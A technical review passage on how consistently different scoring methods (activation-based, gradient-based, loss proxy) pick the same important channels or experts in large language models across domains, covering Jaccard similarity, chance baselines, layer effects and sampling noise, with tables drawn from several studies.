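Jaccard similarity more than triples from the smallest set to the largest, while the multiple of chance falls to a fifteenth of its value, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about which sets agree best. The multiple is misleading here because its maximum is 1/p, which is 1,000 for a top set of 0.1% but only 20 for one of 5%. Kuncheva's index, which corrects for chance and has the same maximum at every size, also rises, so the larger sets do agree better in this case. Cherilyn and Safaai also found that Jaccard similarity between supernode sets from different domains rises with set size.

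One reason for such a trend is that a small top set has a larger share of its channels near the cut-off, where slight changes in score move them in or out. If the set is the top 50% of a layer's channels, a channel in the top 1% on one text would have to fall into the bottom half on another to leave the set.

A conclusion is safer if it holds at several cut-offs. Using the top 0.1% of neurons, *Modular Cognitive Architecture* found a Jaccard similarity of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. The paper found the same pattern at cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%. Its main comparison uses the same cut-off and formula for both overlaps, so the choice of measure cannot explain the difference. Tasks from different domains still share far more neurons than random sets would, because a Jaccard similarity of 3.0% in sets of 0.1% corresponds to a shared fraction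 of 5.8%, or 58 times chance.

### Why a high rank correlation can hide a changed top set

Some studies avoid choosing a cut-off by comparing the full rankings, usually with Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the channels' ranks on the two texts. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Most stability measures apply only to selected subsets, but some, including Spearman correlation, require full ranked lists (Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell, 2020).

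Spearman correlation weights every part of the ranking equally. A fall from rank 1 to rank 200 counts as much as a fall from rank 7,000 to rank 7,199, although only the first changes the top set. The top 1% also contains too few channels to affect the correlation much.

The Spearman correlation across all channels can differ greatly from the overlap between the top sets. If the top fraction f of a long ranking is shuffled at random and the rest is left in place, the correlation between the old and new rankings is on average about 1 − f³. For a layer with 14,336 channels, shuffling the top tenth between one text and another therefore gives a correlation of about 0.999. The second text's top 1% is then a random tenth of the shuffled channels, so it shares about 10% of its members with the first text's top 1%, and the Jaccard similarity is about 0.053. If instead the top 1% stays the same and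 all the other channels are shuffled, the correlation is about 0.03 even though the top sets are identical.

In real rankings too, a high correlation can accompany a much lower overlap between sets. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by LRP on WikiText-2 and on C4. The Spearman correlation was 0.92, but the Jaccard similarity was 0.65 for the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and 0.58 for the lowest 20%. Ordinary noise spread over the whole ranking would produce similar figures. If the scores on two texts followed a joint normal distribution with the same correlation of 0.92, Jaccard similarity would be about 0.7 for a set of 30% and about 0.4 for a set of 1%. A correlation above 0.9 is therefore compatible with substantial changes in the top 1%, and a study that reports only the correlation does not show whether those changes occurred.

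Cherilyn and Safaai made a similar choice when they checked LP against ablation. Because the effects of removing single channels are sparse and noisy, they judged a correlation over all channels uninformative. They instead tested whether the channels with the highest LP scores were the ones whose removal did the most damage.

The difficulty comes from ranking all the channels, not from using correlation. *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* (Nogueira and Brown, 2016) found that Pearson correlation has all the properties the paper required of a stability measure. Pearson correlation can be applied to top sets by writing each set as a list with a 1 for every selected channel and a 0 for every other. For two sets of equal size, the correlation between the lists equals (s − p)/(1 − p), which is Kuncheva's index.

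### Averages, several texts at once, and removed channels

A published overlap is often an average over dozens of layers and several pairs of texts. An average Jaccard similarity of 0.06 over 32 layers could mean 0.06 in every layer. It could also mean 0.01 in 28 layers and 0.41 in the other four, in which case the top sets would be fairly stable in those four layers and almost completely different in the rest. Cherilyn and Safaai report their cross-domain overlap as a mean, without the chance level or the spread over layers, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

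Eswar and colleagues compared the rows chosen for removal using weight size, Wanda and mean activation when 30% of the rows of Llama-3.1-8B were removed. The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.72 for attention rows and 0.44 for feed-forward rows, a difference that a single average of 0.58 would hide.

Averaging over pairs of texts also hides whether the same channels recur each time. Suppose four domains each give a top set of 143 channels, and every pair of sets has 16 in common. All the pairs could share the same 16 channels, or each pair could share a different 16, with no channel in all four sets. The pairwise Jaccard similarity is 0.059 in both cases. The overlap of all four sets, meaning the number of channels in every set divided by the number in any set, is 0.031 in the first case and zero in the second.

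Overlap of this kind cannot exceed the lowest pairwise value, and it tends to fall as the number of sets grows. For text written by GPT-2, Blicharz and Grunwald's 15 runs had an average pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.67. Across all the runs, 146 neurons appeared at least once and 60 appeared in at least 80% of runs. That ratio is only 0.41, even though neurons did not have to appear in every run to count as recurring.

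Pruning studies often compare the channels or rows that a method would remove, and Jaccard similarity can differ between the removed and kept sets. For LRP, Eswar and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 0.65 between the least important 30% of rows selected with WikiText-2 and with C4. For the 70% of rows that the same two selections keep, the similarity is 0.83. Kuncheva's index is 0.69 for both the removed and the kept rows. None of these figures shows how far the top 1% agrees, because rows near the top could change order without crossing the cut-off at 30% from the bottom.

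### When random selection is the wrong baseline

The chance level p assumes that every channel is equally likely to be selected. Selections across a whole model often break this assumption by favouring certain layers. Li and Li's top sets hold 983 of 98,304 neurons, spread over 24 layers, but the two most similar grammar tasks each have about 40% of their top neurons in the first layer. Two random sets with 40% of their members in that layer would share about 4.2% of them, rather than 1%. This overlap would look like four times chance, although it came only from both sets favouring the same layer.

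Li and Li object more generally to reporting overlap as a multiple of chance. Before training, these two tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons, about 15 times the random level. Two pairs of less closely related grammar tasks shared 4.2% after the first training step, and the 15.3% overlap is only 3.6 times that baseline. Li and Li argue that the larger multiple inflates the effect because it includes overlap that many tasks show regardless of their content.

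A measured baseline tests something narrower, and its value depends on which pairs the researcher picks. A more mechanical way to solve the layer problem is to draw random sets with the same number of channels from each layer as the real sets. Eswar and colleagues used such sets as a control for their ablations, and the same sets could supply a chance level for overlap. Supernodes don't need this adjustment because they are defined as 1% of the channels in every layer.

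## What do studies using one kind of score find across domains?

Several studies have compared important channels on different texts using only one kind of score. The studies differ in model, texts, set size and type of channel, so a difference between two of their results may not be due to the score. Cherilyn and Safaai computed both kinds of score on the same texts, as did Eswar and colleagues, so their results are better suited to comparing activation-based with gradient-based scores. The single-score studies add more models and kinds of text, and they show that activation-based selections can be very stable or can mostly change, depending on where the channels are in the model and exactly how the score works.

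### Early evidence for fixed outlier channels

The expectation that activation-based selections are stable comes largely from quantization research between 2022 and 2024. *LLM.int8()* (2022) found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large language models have far larger values than the rest, and that these coordinates are the same in most layers and at most tokens. Its quantization method keeps those coordinates in higher precision and rounds the others more coarsely.

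Two later methods relied on the same regularity. *SmoothQuant* (2022), as *HADVQ* summarises it, shifts outliers from the activations to the weights, which are easier to quantize. It uses a fixed scaling factor for each channel, so it works best if the channels with extreme values stay the same after calibration. *AWQ* (2023) uses activations to find a small set of channels that need protection. When its calibration text came from a different domain than the test text, the quantized model's perplexity rose only slightly. This result does not show that the method protected the same channels each time.

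*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) described a more extreme case, in which a few activations are thousands of times larger than typical ones, appear at fixed coordinates, and stay nearly constant whatever the input.

Most of this evidence is about residual-stream coordinates. The early findings are a weak guide to feed-forward channels, because those channels have gates that can shut them off on some kinds of text, while residual-stream coordinates do not.

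### Activation-based selections that change little

*HiFA4* directly tested whether outlier channels stay the same across prompts. It ran five models on eight prompts covering code generation, mathematical reasoning, factual questions, dialogue and narrative text. For each prompt, it selected the 5% of attention channels with the largest maximum activation in the model's first layer, then averaged the Jaccard similarity of the selected sets over all 28 pairs of prompts. The shared fractions in this table are approximated from those averages.

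| Model | Mean J | Shared fraction | Largest key value ÷ 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.707 | 0.83 | 14.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.676 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.679 | 0.81 | 4.8 |
| Phi-4B | 0.786 | 0.88 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.887 | 0.94 | 3.6 |

Random sets of this size would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.026. Changing the prompt replaced only 6 to 19% of the selected channels, even when the prompts were as different as code and narrative. *HiFA4* concludes that which channels are outliers is intrinsic to the model.

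*HiFA4* also attributes the large key values in channel 51 of Qwen3-8B's first layer to a learned weight. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys. Before the comparison, Qwen3-8B divides each key by its root mean square and multiplies every channel by a learned weight. In the first layer, the weight for channel 51 is about 34, roughly 12 times the average over all layers. In one trace, this step raised the channel's value from about 1.08 to about 155. The weight is the same for every text, so channel 51 should nearly always rank near the top. Its reported maximum still varies from about 105 to 221, depending on the text and on how *HiFA4* combined the values.

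Fixed weights that create extreme channels don't explain the stability of the rest of the set. In the table, the two models with the weakest outliers have the highest similarity. If those weights were the main source of stability, the models with the strongest outliers should have the most stable sets. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the outlier ratio comes from each model's most extreme layer, which isn't always the first. Still, the stability in Mistral-7B must have some other cause.

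The meaning of the similarity scores depends partly on how many channels are in each set. An attention head in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B has 128 channels, so 5% is about six. If *HiFA4* counted channels within a head, replacing one of the six would lower the similarity to 0.71, and the scores for those two models would correspond to about one changed channel per pair of prompts.

The result may also depend on the choice of the first layer. In Qwen3-8B, the largest key value in that layer is 13 times the 99th percentile, but in every other layer it is less than twice. Where no channel stands out, a small change in activation can move a channel across the cut-off, so the sets of important channels in later layers may well be less stable.

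*HADVQ* compared whole datasets rather than single prompts. It scored each channel in Qwen3-1.7B by multiplying the channel's activation power by the squared length of the matching weight column. It then selected the top 1% of channels with each of three calibration sets: the Pile, C4 and BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions with short Wikipedia passages.

| Calibration sets | Reported overlap | J, if the figure is a shared fraction |
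|---|---|---|
| The Pile and C4 | 91.7% | 0.85 |
| BoolQ and C4 | 80.4% | 0.67 |
| The Pile and BoolQ | 78.7% | 0.65 |

The main text calls the measure an "overlap ratio" and gives no formula. The figures might be the fractions of channels shared, as the last column assumes, or Jaccard similarities, in which case the shared fractions would be 96%, 89% and 88%. The conclusion changes little, because the overlap is far above the 1% expected for random sets either way.

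The result is less informative about feed-forward channels. *HADVQ* defines a channel as one input of a weight matrix. Each block of this model has seven large matrices, and five of them (the query, key, value, gate and up projections) take their input from the residual stream. Only the down projection takes the feed-forward channels as input. The reported overlap combines the matrices, so the well-known fixed outliers of the residual stream could account for much of it. The weight length is also the same for every text, which helps keep the ranking stable.

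Changing a fifth of the set might not matter much for *HADVQ*'s purpose. In Qwen3-8B, with all other weights compressed to about two bits, perplexity on WikiText-2 was 14.2 with no protected channels, 12.4 with the top 0.5% protected and 12.1 with the top 1% protected. The top half of the set therefore provided about 85% of the benefit. The channels that change with the text are probably mostly those near the cut-off, in which case the compressed model would lose little. The test also shows that channels selected on the Pile were useful on encyclopedia text.

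None of these datasets consists only of code or mathematics, so *HADVQ* tested how far the selection changes between fairly similar kinds of text.

### Feed-forward channels change more than attention channels

*RACE* also scores channels without a gradient, but most of the feed-forward channels it selected changed between domains. It compared MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), MBPP+ (378 short Python problems) and WikiText-2. In each layer, it selected the top channels for each source and calculated the three-way overlap. Its attention channels are coordinates of the attention heads' combined output, whereas *HiFA4* studied the queries and keys.

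| Set size | Attention channels | Feed-forward channels | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.264 | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.110 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.004 |

These figures are three-way overlaps, so comparing them directly with the pairwise ones from *HiFA4* would make stability look too low. They are easier to interpret as shares of each source's set. In a layer with the average values for the top 1%, all three sources have in common between 12 and 22% of each source's feed-forward channels and between 35 and 52% of its attention channels. The exact shares depend on how many channels are common to only two of the sources. Even the upper limit of 22% for feed-forward channels is far below the 79 to 92% in *HADVQ*.

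Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, including how their scores are calculated. *RACE* multiplies a channel's activation by the match between its output weights and the direction of the layer's total output at that token. That direction varies with the text because it also depends on the activations of the other channels. A gradient-based score uses the gradient at the layer's output in place of this direction. *RACE* therefore has a second factor that varies with the text, although it never computes a gradient. In *HADVQ*'s score, the second factor is a weight length, which is fixed. If this difference explains the gap, the number of factors that depend on the text matters more than whether one of them is a gradient.

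*RACE* used the same formula for attention and feed-forward channels, so the score can't explain the difference between them. *RACE* suggests that attention channels do more general work that every domain needs, such as moving and combining information. A simpler explanation is that the feed-forward gate can bring a channel's output close to zero on one kind of text, while a standard attention layer has no such gate on the heads' output. Both explanations could be true, and the overlap figures don't distinguish between them.

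Part of the change may come from the procedure. For mathematics and code, the model generated answers, and *RACE* scored channels only on the generated tokens. For WikiText-2, the model read existing text, and every token counted. The comparison with WikiText-2 therefore reflects both a change of domain and a change from generating text to reading it. The amounts of text also differed widely, with about 705,000 scored tokens for mathematics and 99,000 for code in runs on Qwen3-4B. The score's own settings had little influence, with the top 1% of channels having a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.98 across a wide range of settings.

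### Do the changed channels matter?

Low overlap matters only if the channels that differ between domains affect the model. *RACE* tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. It ranked feed-forward channels on MATH-500, removed from the list those that also ranked high on WikiText-2, and silenced the top 50 remaining channels in each layer, about 0.35% of the layer's channels.

| Test | Intact model | 50 mathematics channels per layer silenced |
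|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.4% | 8.8% |
| AMC, competition mathematics | 24.6% | 2.2% |
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| ARC, school science questions | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The model lost most of its mathematical ability but kept nearly all of its performance on general questions. Accuracy also fell on AMC, whose problems *RACE* hadn't used to select the channels, so the selection reflects more than the particular problems in MATH-500. These channels are important, but a researcher who calibrated this score only on encyclopedia text would have missed them, so at least part of the change between domains is real.

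Channels selected on code are not always specific to code. In another test on Qwen3-4B, *RACE* silenced the five feed-forward channels per layer that scored highest on MBPP+, this time including those that also ranked high on WikiText-2. Silencing these 180 channels, out of roughly 350,000 in the model, raised perplexity by 264% on MBPP+ and by 741% on WikiText-2. The top-ranked code channels were evidently even more necessary for ordinary prose.

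In attention, by contrast, silencing the top five channels per layer for code raised perplexity by 30% on MBPP+ but only 6% on WikiText-2, even though attention sets overlap more between domains. The amount of overlap therefore poorly predicts how much damage a set chosen on one domain will do in another. A few shared channels with very large effects can outweigh many that differ, but Jaccard similarity counts all channels equally.

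### Selecting experts instead of channels

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Different tokens use different experts, so the channels in use depend explicitly on the text. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied how to pick which experts to keep. Its main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. The paper's best method kept eight experts per layer and joined them into one ordinary feed-forward layer. Each expert is 768 channels wide, so picking an expert means picking a block of 768 channels.

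All seven of their scores need only forward passes. Some measure how often the router chooses an expert. Another measures how confident the router is on the tokens it sends to an expert, so a rarely used specialist can still score high. The best score also accounts for the size of the experts' outputs and penalises experts that duplicate each other.

On the same calibration text, the frequency-based scores selected nearly identical experts, but the best score had an overlap of at most 0.08 with any of them. This is close to chance, since two random choices of eight experts out of 128 would have an expected shared fraction of 0.06, or a Jaccard similarity of 0.03. Two activation-based scores can therefore disagree almost completely even on the same text, so the label "activation-based" is a poor guide to what a score will select.

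The calibration domain mattered less than the choice of score, at least for the finished model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text by default. Switching to another domain changed final accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points, while the choice of score changed it by 5.7 points on average. We can't tell from accuracy how many of the selected experts changed, because after selecting them the researchers trained the new model on hundreds of millions of tokens to imitate the original, which can compensate for a different starting selection.

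They also found that the selection was robust to the calibration sample's size and sequence length. A theorem in the paper supports part of this. If the calibration tokens are drawn independently from one distribution and there are enough of them, then with high probability the selected set will be nearly as good by the selection criterion as the best possible set. But two sets with few experts in common could be equally good, especially when many experts are near-duplicates. The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply when the text changes from prose to code.

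### A gradient-based comparison of 46 tasks

The broadest gradient-based comparison is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which covers 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It groups the tasks into four domains by the human brain network that supports them: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and code, so mathematics and code are one domain here but two in *RACE*.

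The score, called attribution patching, estimates what would happen if a channel took the activation it has on a slightly different problem.

1. Each test item is a pair of problems that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
2. The model processes both problems, and the software records the activation of every feed-forward channel.
3. A backward pass computes how the model's preference for one answer over the other depends on each activation.
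4. The score is the difference between the two activations multiplied by that gradient.
5. The top 0.1% of channels for a task form its set.

The sets from tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard similarity of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains (p < 0.0001). The same pattern appeared in each of the six models and each of the four domains.

The important channels were concentrated in the middle and late layers, which makes overlap by chance somewhat more likely. But even if all the sets came from the same quarter of the layers, random sets would share only 0.4% of their channels, far less than the 5.8% that tasks from different domains share.

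The design probably lowers the overlap between domains, because a channel with the same activation on both problems in a pair gets a score of zero. A channel that the model needs to process any English sentence would often behave identically on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it would be left out of the set even if removing it would badly damage the model. The loss proxy does not subtract activations in this way, so general-purpose channels can rank high on every text. The 3.0% figure therefore applies to channels that distinguish one answer from another, and is little evidence about the channels that the model needs throughout a text.

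The selections were meaningful for this narrower purpose. For all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, the study replaced the activations of the first task's top channels with those from the alternative problem and measured accuracy on the second task.

| Domain of the selected channels | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
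| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Setting the channels to zero or to their average gave similar results, so the differences between domains are unlikely to be only noise in the gradient. However, 12.9% is a low overlap for tasks that supposedly rely on the same machinery. It means that, on average, only about 23% of a task's top channels were also in the set for another task in the same domain. A researcher who calibrated on one formal-reasoning task would not get a reliable list of "formal reasoning channels".

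### Does overlap follow the similarity of the texts?

In most of these results, more similar texts share more important channels. In *HADVQ*, the channels identified with the Pile and C4, two broad collections that both include web pages, matched each other more closely than either set matched the channels identified with BoolQ. With only three datasets, though, the difference could be due to BoolQ's question format rather than its subject matter.

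*Modular Cognitive Architecture* makes many more comparisons, using 46 tasks from four domains. Different versions of the same kind of task, such as arithmetic problems in several formats, used the same channels. Mathematics and code shared substantially more channels than mathematics and physical reasoning did. Grouping the tasks only by the overlap between their channels closely reproduced the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give.

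Shared vocabulary could also explain the pattern, because physical reasoning tasks mention objects and materials while social ones mention people and feelings. The study tested this with GPT-2, an old and much weaker model that represents the meanings of such words but performed no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. If vocabulary alone produced the pattern, GPT-2 should have shown it too, but its channels only separated language from the other domains and did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The comparison isn't decisive, since GPT-2 also differs from the six larger models in size and training. The study also compared overlap directly with the similarity of the prompts' meanings, and found that overlap carried information about the domains beyond that similarity.

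The silencing tests in *RACE* are consistent with these findings. *RACE* removed channels that also ranked high on WikiText-2 from each subject's list, then silenced the top 1% of the remaining feed-forward channels in each layer of Qwen3-4B.

| Channels selected on | Rise in perplexity on MBPP+ (code) | On MATH-500 | On WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77% | 24% | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 25% | 129% | 3% |

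Each set did the most damage in its own domain, but it also harmed the other technical domain much more than encyclopedia text (WikiText-2). The effect on WikiText-2 was small partly because the filter was designed to exclude channels that matter there. But the filter treated mathematics and code alike, so the damage each set did in the other domain suggests that the two depend on some of the same channels.

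Differences also appear within what most studies would call one domain. *RACE* collected 1,000 Python statements containing comprehensions, a compact way to build a list or similar collection in one expression. It used them to select ten channels per layer. Silencing these channels cut the number of MBPP+ answers that used a comprehension from 55 to 16, while silencing ten per layer selected on MBPP+ itself cut it only to 44. Both calibration sets were Python code, but the narrower one selected channels with a much larger effect on comprehensions, so a label such as "code" doesn't determine which channels will rank highest.

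### Differences between layers

In *RACE*, the three-way overlap for the top 1% of feed-forward channels had a mean of 0.085 across layers and a standard deviation of 0.052. For attention, the mean was 0.264 and the standard deviation was 0.099. The feed-forward overlap therefore varied more across layers relative to its mean.

The distribution of scores across layers varied less between domains than the set of high-scoring channels did. In Qwen3-4B, *RACE* found fewer high-scoring channels in the middle layers than in the early and late ones for both mathematics and code, especially among feed-forward channels.

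*Modular Cognitive Architecture* found a similar separation. The important channels for all four domains were in the same middle and late layers, but mostly differed between domains. Only the language tasks had a substantial number in the early layers. The study suggests that early layers analyse the wording of a problem and later layers do the reasoning. Li and Li found that the top neurons for two grammar tasks were concentrated in the first layer, which is consistent with this, although their model was small and early in training.

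Early layers might have more stable sets than late ones if every text needs the same early analysis of wording. The task study can't confirm this, because its paired problems cancel out much of the processing they share. *HiFA4* found high overlap in the first layer but did not report the same test for later layers.

### Overlap and chance levels compared

In the table below, J is pairwise Jaccard similarity except in the rows for *RACE*, which give the overlap of three sets at once.

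| Study | Unit | Score | Set size | Texts compared | Overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HiFA4* | Attention channels, first layer | Maximum activation | 5% | Eight varied prompts | J = 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.026 |
| *HADVQ* | Inputs of weight matrices | Activation power times squared weight length | 1% | The Pile, C4, BoolQ | 78.7 to 91.7%, formula not given | 1% as a shared fraction, 0.5% as J |
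| *RACE* | Attention output channels | Activation times match with the layer's output, minus a margin for uncertainty | 1% | Mathematics, code, WikiText-2 | 0.264 | 0.00003 |
| *RACE* | Feed-forward channels | Same | 1% | Same | 0.085 | 0.00003 |
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture* | Feed-forward channels | Activation difference times gradient | 0.1% | Tasks in the same domain | J = 0.129 | 0.0005 |
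| *Modular Cognitive Architecture* | Feed-forward channels | Same | 0.1% | Tasks in different domains | J = 0.030 | 0.0005 |

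## Why do gradient-based sets change more, and how much of the change is noise?

Gradient-based supernode sets from different domains have an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.06, and Cherilyn and Safaai found about 3.7 times as much overlap between sets chosen by activation. Activation-based scores may change less because they contain terms that hardly depend on the text. The loss gradient may also actually depend on what the model has to predict. Or gradient-based scores may be noisier, in which case they would also pick different channels for two samples of encyclopedia prose. These explanations can all be true at once. More calibration text would reduce noise, but it would not remove a real dependence on the domain.

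### Terms that barely change with the text

A score based only on the size of a channel's weights would select the same channels on every text. Wanda comes close to this in the gate and up projections, where the text affects its ranking only through the typical sizes of the shared inputs. Mean activation has no weight term, but a row with large weights tends to produce large outputs on almost any text. In Llama-3.1-8B, both scores pick out nearly the same low-ranked rows on WikiText-2 as on C4. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to weight statistics and overall activation levels, which they say barely shift between the two corpora.

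Data from Eswar and colleagues allow a rough check of whether the weights are the main source of stability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation with plain weight size is 0.72 for Wanda and 0.71 for mean activation. In Qwen3-8B, it is only 0.45 and 0.32, so both scores should be less stable there if stability comes mainly from the weights. This was true of mean activation. When the calibration set was cut from 128 samples to 8, the rows it selected had a Jaccard similarity with the original selection of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.88 in Qwen3-8B. Wanda stayed at about 0.98 in both models, so its stability can't come only from its resemblance to weight size. The input sizes it uses are probably steady too, and summing over thousands of inputs averages out much of the remaining error.

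Ranking channels from all layers in one list also makes these rankings more stable. If one layer's scores are ten times another's on every text, its channels will mostly rank above the other layer's whichever text is used. This would make all of the audit's scores look more stable, including the gradient-based ones. Supernodes are unaffected because they are defined by ranking channels within each layer.

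Fixed terms explain less about feed-forward channels. The overlap Cherilyn and Safaai report for activation-based sets corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.22, so about 60% of the channels still change between domains. They suggest that activation outliers depend more on the model or its architecture than supernodes do, but the text still has plenty of influence through the gate.

### What the gradient adds

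A channel's activation at one position depends only on the text up to that position, while its gradient also depends on the text after it. Two documents with the same first half and different second halves give identical activations in the first half, but different gradients.

The gradient also depends on how hard the next token is to predict. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's output score is p − 1. This derivative is −0.01 when p is 0.99 and −0.9 when p is 0.1. LP squares the gradient, so with everything else equal, the harder token contributes 8,100 times as much. LP therefore gives higher scores to channels that are active where the next token is hard to predict, and those places differ between domains. In code, for example, a closing bracket may be easy to predict and a new variable name hard.

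Cherilyn and Safaai measured how much each part of LP contributes to its concentration. For each quantity in this table, they calculated the share of its total that falls in the top 1% of channels. An even spread would give 1%.

| Quantity | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation power, E[u²] | 27.0% | 21.1% |
| Squared gradient, E[s²] | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Product of the two averages, E[u²] · E[s²] | 38.3% | 32.1% |
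| Exact LP, ½E[(u·s)²] | 40.2% | 61.4% |

The 40.2% for the smaller model is lower than the per-layer median of 58.7% because the comparison combines the layers differently. The last two rows differ only in the order of multiplying and averaging. Exact LP multiplies first, so it includes the effect of large activations and large gradients occurring at the same tokens, while the product of averages leaves it out. Including this effect raises the concentration from 32.1% to 61.4% in the 70B model, but by only about two percentage points in the 8B model.

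The joint term may still affect which channels rank highest in the 8B model. The top 1% of channels by LP and the top 1% by activation share only about a tenth of their members. The average squared gradient is spread fairly evenly over channels, so multiplying by it should change the activation ranking only moderately. The small overlap therefore suggests that much of the LP ranking depends on which channels have large activations and large gradients at the same tokens.

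The split describes how concentrated the scores are, so it is not evidence that this joint term changes with the domain. A strong joint term could pick out the same channels on every text. A direct test would be to compute all four quantities on encyclopedia prose, web pages, code and scientific papers, and compare the top sets for each. If the sets for E[u²] and E[s²] were both stable and those for LP were not, the joint term would be responsible. But if the joint term depends on a few tokens where both factors are large, the score would also be sensitive to which tokens are sampled.

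### The sampling error of the loss proxy

The error in LP from using a limited sample follows from a short calculation.

1. Let q = u·s at one token. LP is half the average of q², so its relative error is the relative error of that average.
2. The variance of q² from token to token is E[q⁴] − (E[q²])².
3. Let κ = E[q⁴] / (E[q²])². This is the kurtosis of q, a measure of how far rare large values dominate, if q averages zero. The variance is then (κ − 1)(E[q²])².
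4. Averaging over n independent tokens divides the variance by n. Taking the square root and dividing by E[q²] gives a relative standard error of √((κ − 1)/n).

Cherilyn and Safaai use 64 sequences of 512 tokens, so n is 32,768. If the values were normally distributed, κ would be 3 and the error would be under 1%. But activations and gradients in language models have much heavier tails. With an illustrative κ of 10,000, the error would be √(9,999/32,768), or about 55% of the true score.

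A channel would have a κ of 10,000 if q were zero except at one token in 10,000, where it always had the same size. The sample would contain about three such tokens on average. About 4% of samples would contain none, and the channel would score zero in those samples. Reducing the error to 10% would require about a million tokens, roughly 30 times the sample size.

The same calculation shows why LP may be noisier than activation power. If u and s are independent and have mean zero, the kurtosis of their product is the product of their kurtoses. If each has a kurtosis of 100, the relative error on the same text is about 0.055 for activation power and 0.55 for LP.

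Tokens in a sequence are also not independent, because topics and rare words tend to recur. If q² has an average correlation of only 0.01 between tokens in the same sequence, the variance of its average is 1 + 511 × 0.01, or about 6.1, times what it would be with independent tokens. The error for a κ of 10,000 then rises from 0.55 to about 1.4. Cherilyn and Safaai do not determine whether supernodes are tied to particular token positions with massive activations. If a channel's score came entirely from one position in each sequence, the sample would provide only 64 observations of it.

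Even errors this large don't necessarily replace most of the top set, because the true scores differ so much between channels. Suppose the measured scores in a layer follow a log-normal distribution with 58.7% of the total in the top 1%, and every channel has the same relative error. Two independent samples from one domain would then give top sets with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5 if the error is 0.55, and about 0.3 if it is 1.4. Noise alone would lower the similarity to 0.06 only if a typical score were wrong by a factor of about six. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require measuring the kurtosis of q in a real model.

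### What happens with fewer samples

Eswar and colleagues tested how much their selections depend on sample size. They recalculated the scores using 8, 16, 32 and 64 of their usual 128 WikiText-2 samples. For each size, they compared the 30% of rows with the lowest scores with the 30% selected using all 128. The table also gives the similarity between selections made with 128 samples of WikiText-2 and 128 of C4, which they measured only in Llama-3.1-8B.

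| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 samples against 128 | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 against 128 | Llama-3.1-8B, WikiText-2 against C4 | Qwen3-8B, 8 against 128 | Qwen3-8B, 64 against 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.635 | 0.856 | 0.646 | 0.760 | 0.901 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.756 | 0.915 | 0.773 | 0.849 | 0.952 |
| Mean activation | 0.934 | 0.984 | 0.942 | 0.877 | 0.966 |
| Wanda | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.998 |

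For LRP, cutting the sample from 128 to 8 changes the selection about as much as switching to C4 does. The two changes are nearly as close in size for the other scores, and the selections that change most with a smaller sample also change most with a different corpus. Low overlap between corpora is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between domains unless the researchers also measure the noise.

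The difference in stability between the two kinds of score also varies. In Qwen3-8B, with 8 samples, mean activation is only slightly more stable than integrated gradients (0.877 against 0.849). For the lowest 10% of rows, the gap is much wider (0.942 against 0.764).

These figures overstate how well separate sets of samples would agree, because each smaller set is part of the full set of 128. A set of 64, for example, makes up half of the full set. If each score is an average over independent samples with variance σ², the difference between scores from m samples and from the full 128 has variance σ²(1/m − 1/128). For two separate sets of 128, the difference has variance 2σ²/128. The two variances are equal when m is about 43.

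Selections made from two separate sets of 128 WikiText-2 samples should therefore agree about as well as selections made from 128 samples and from a subset of 43 of them. Interpolating between the published results for 32 and 64 samples gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.80 for LRP, 0.89 for integrated gradients and 0.98 for mean activation. The measured similarities between WikiText-2 and C4 are lower, at 0.65, 0.77 and 0.94 respectively. By this estimate, noise accounts for a large part of the change in the gradient-based selections, but the corpus also has an effect. For Wanda, both figures are above 0.99, so there is no clear corpus effect.

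The estimate would be too optimistic if many of the 128 samples came from the same few articles, because new articles would introduce more variation than the nested samples show. The estimate also concerns the lowest 30% of weight rows, so it doesn't apply to supernodes.

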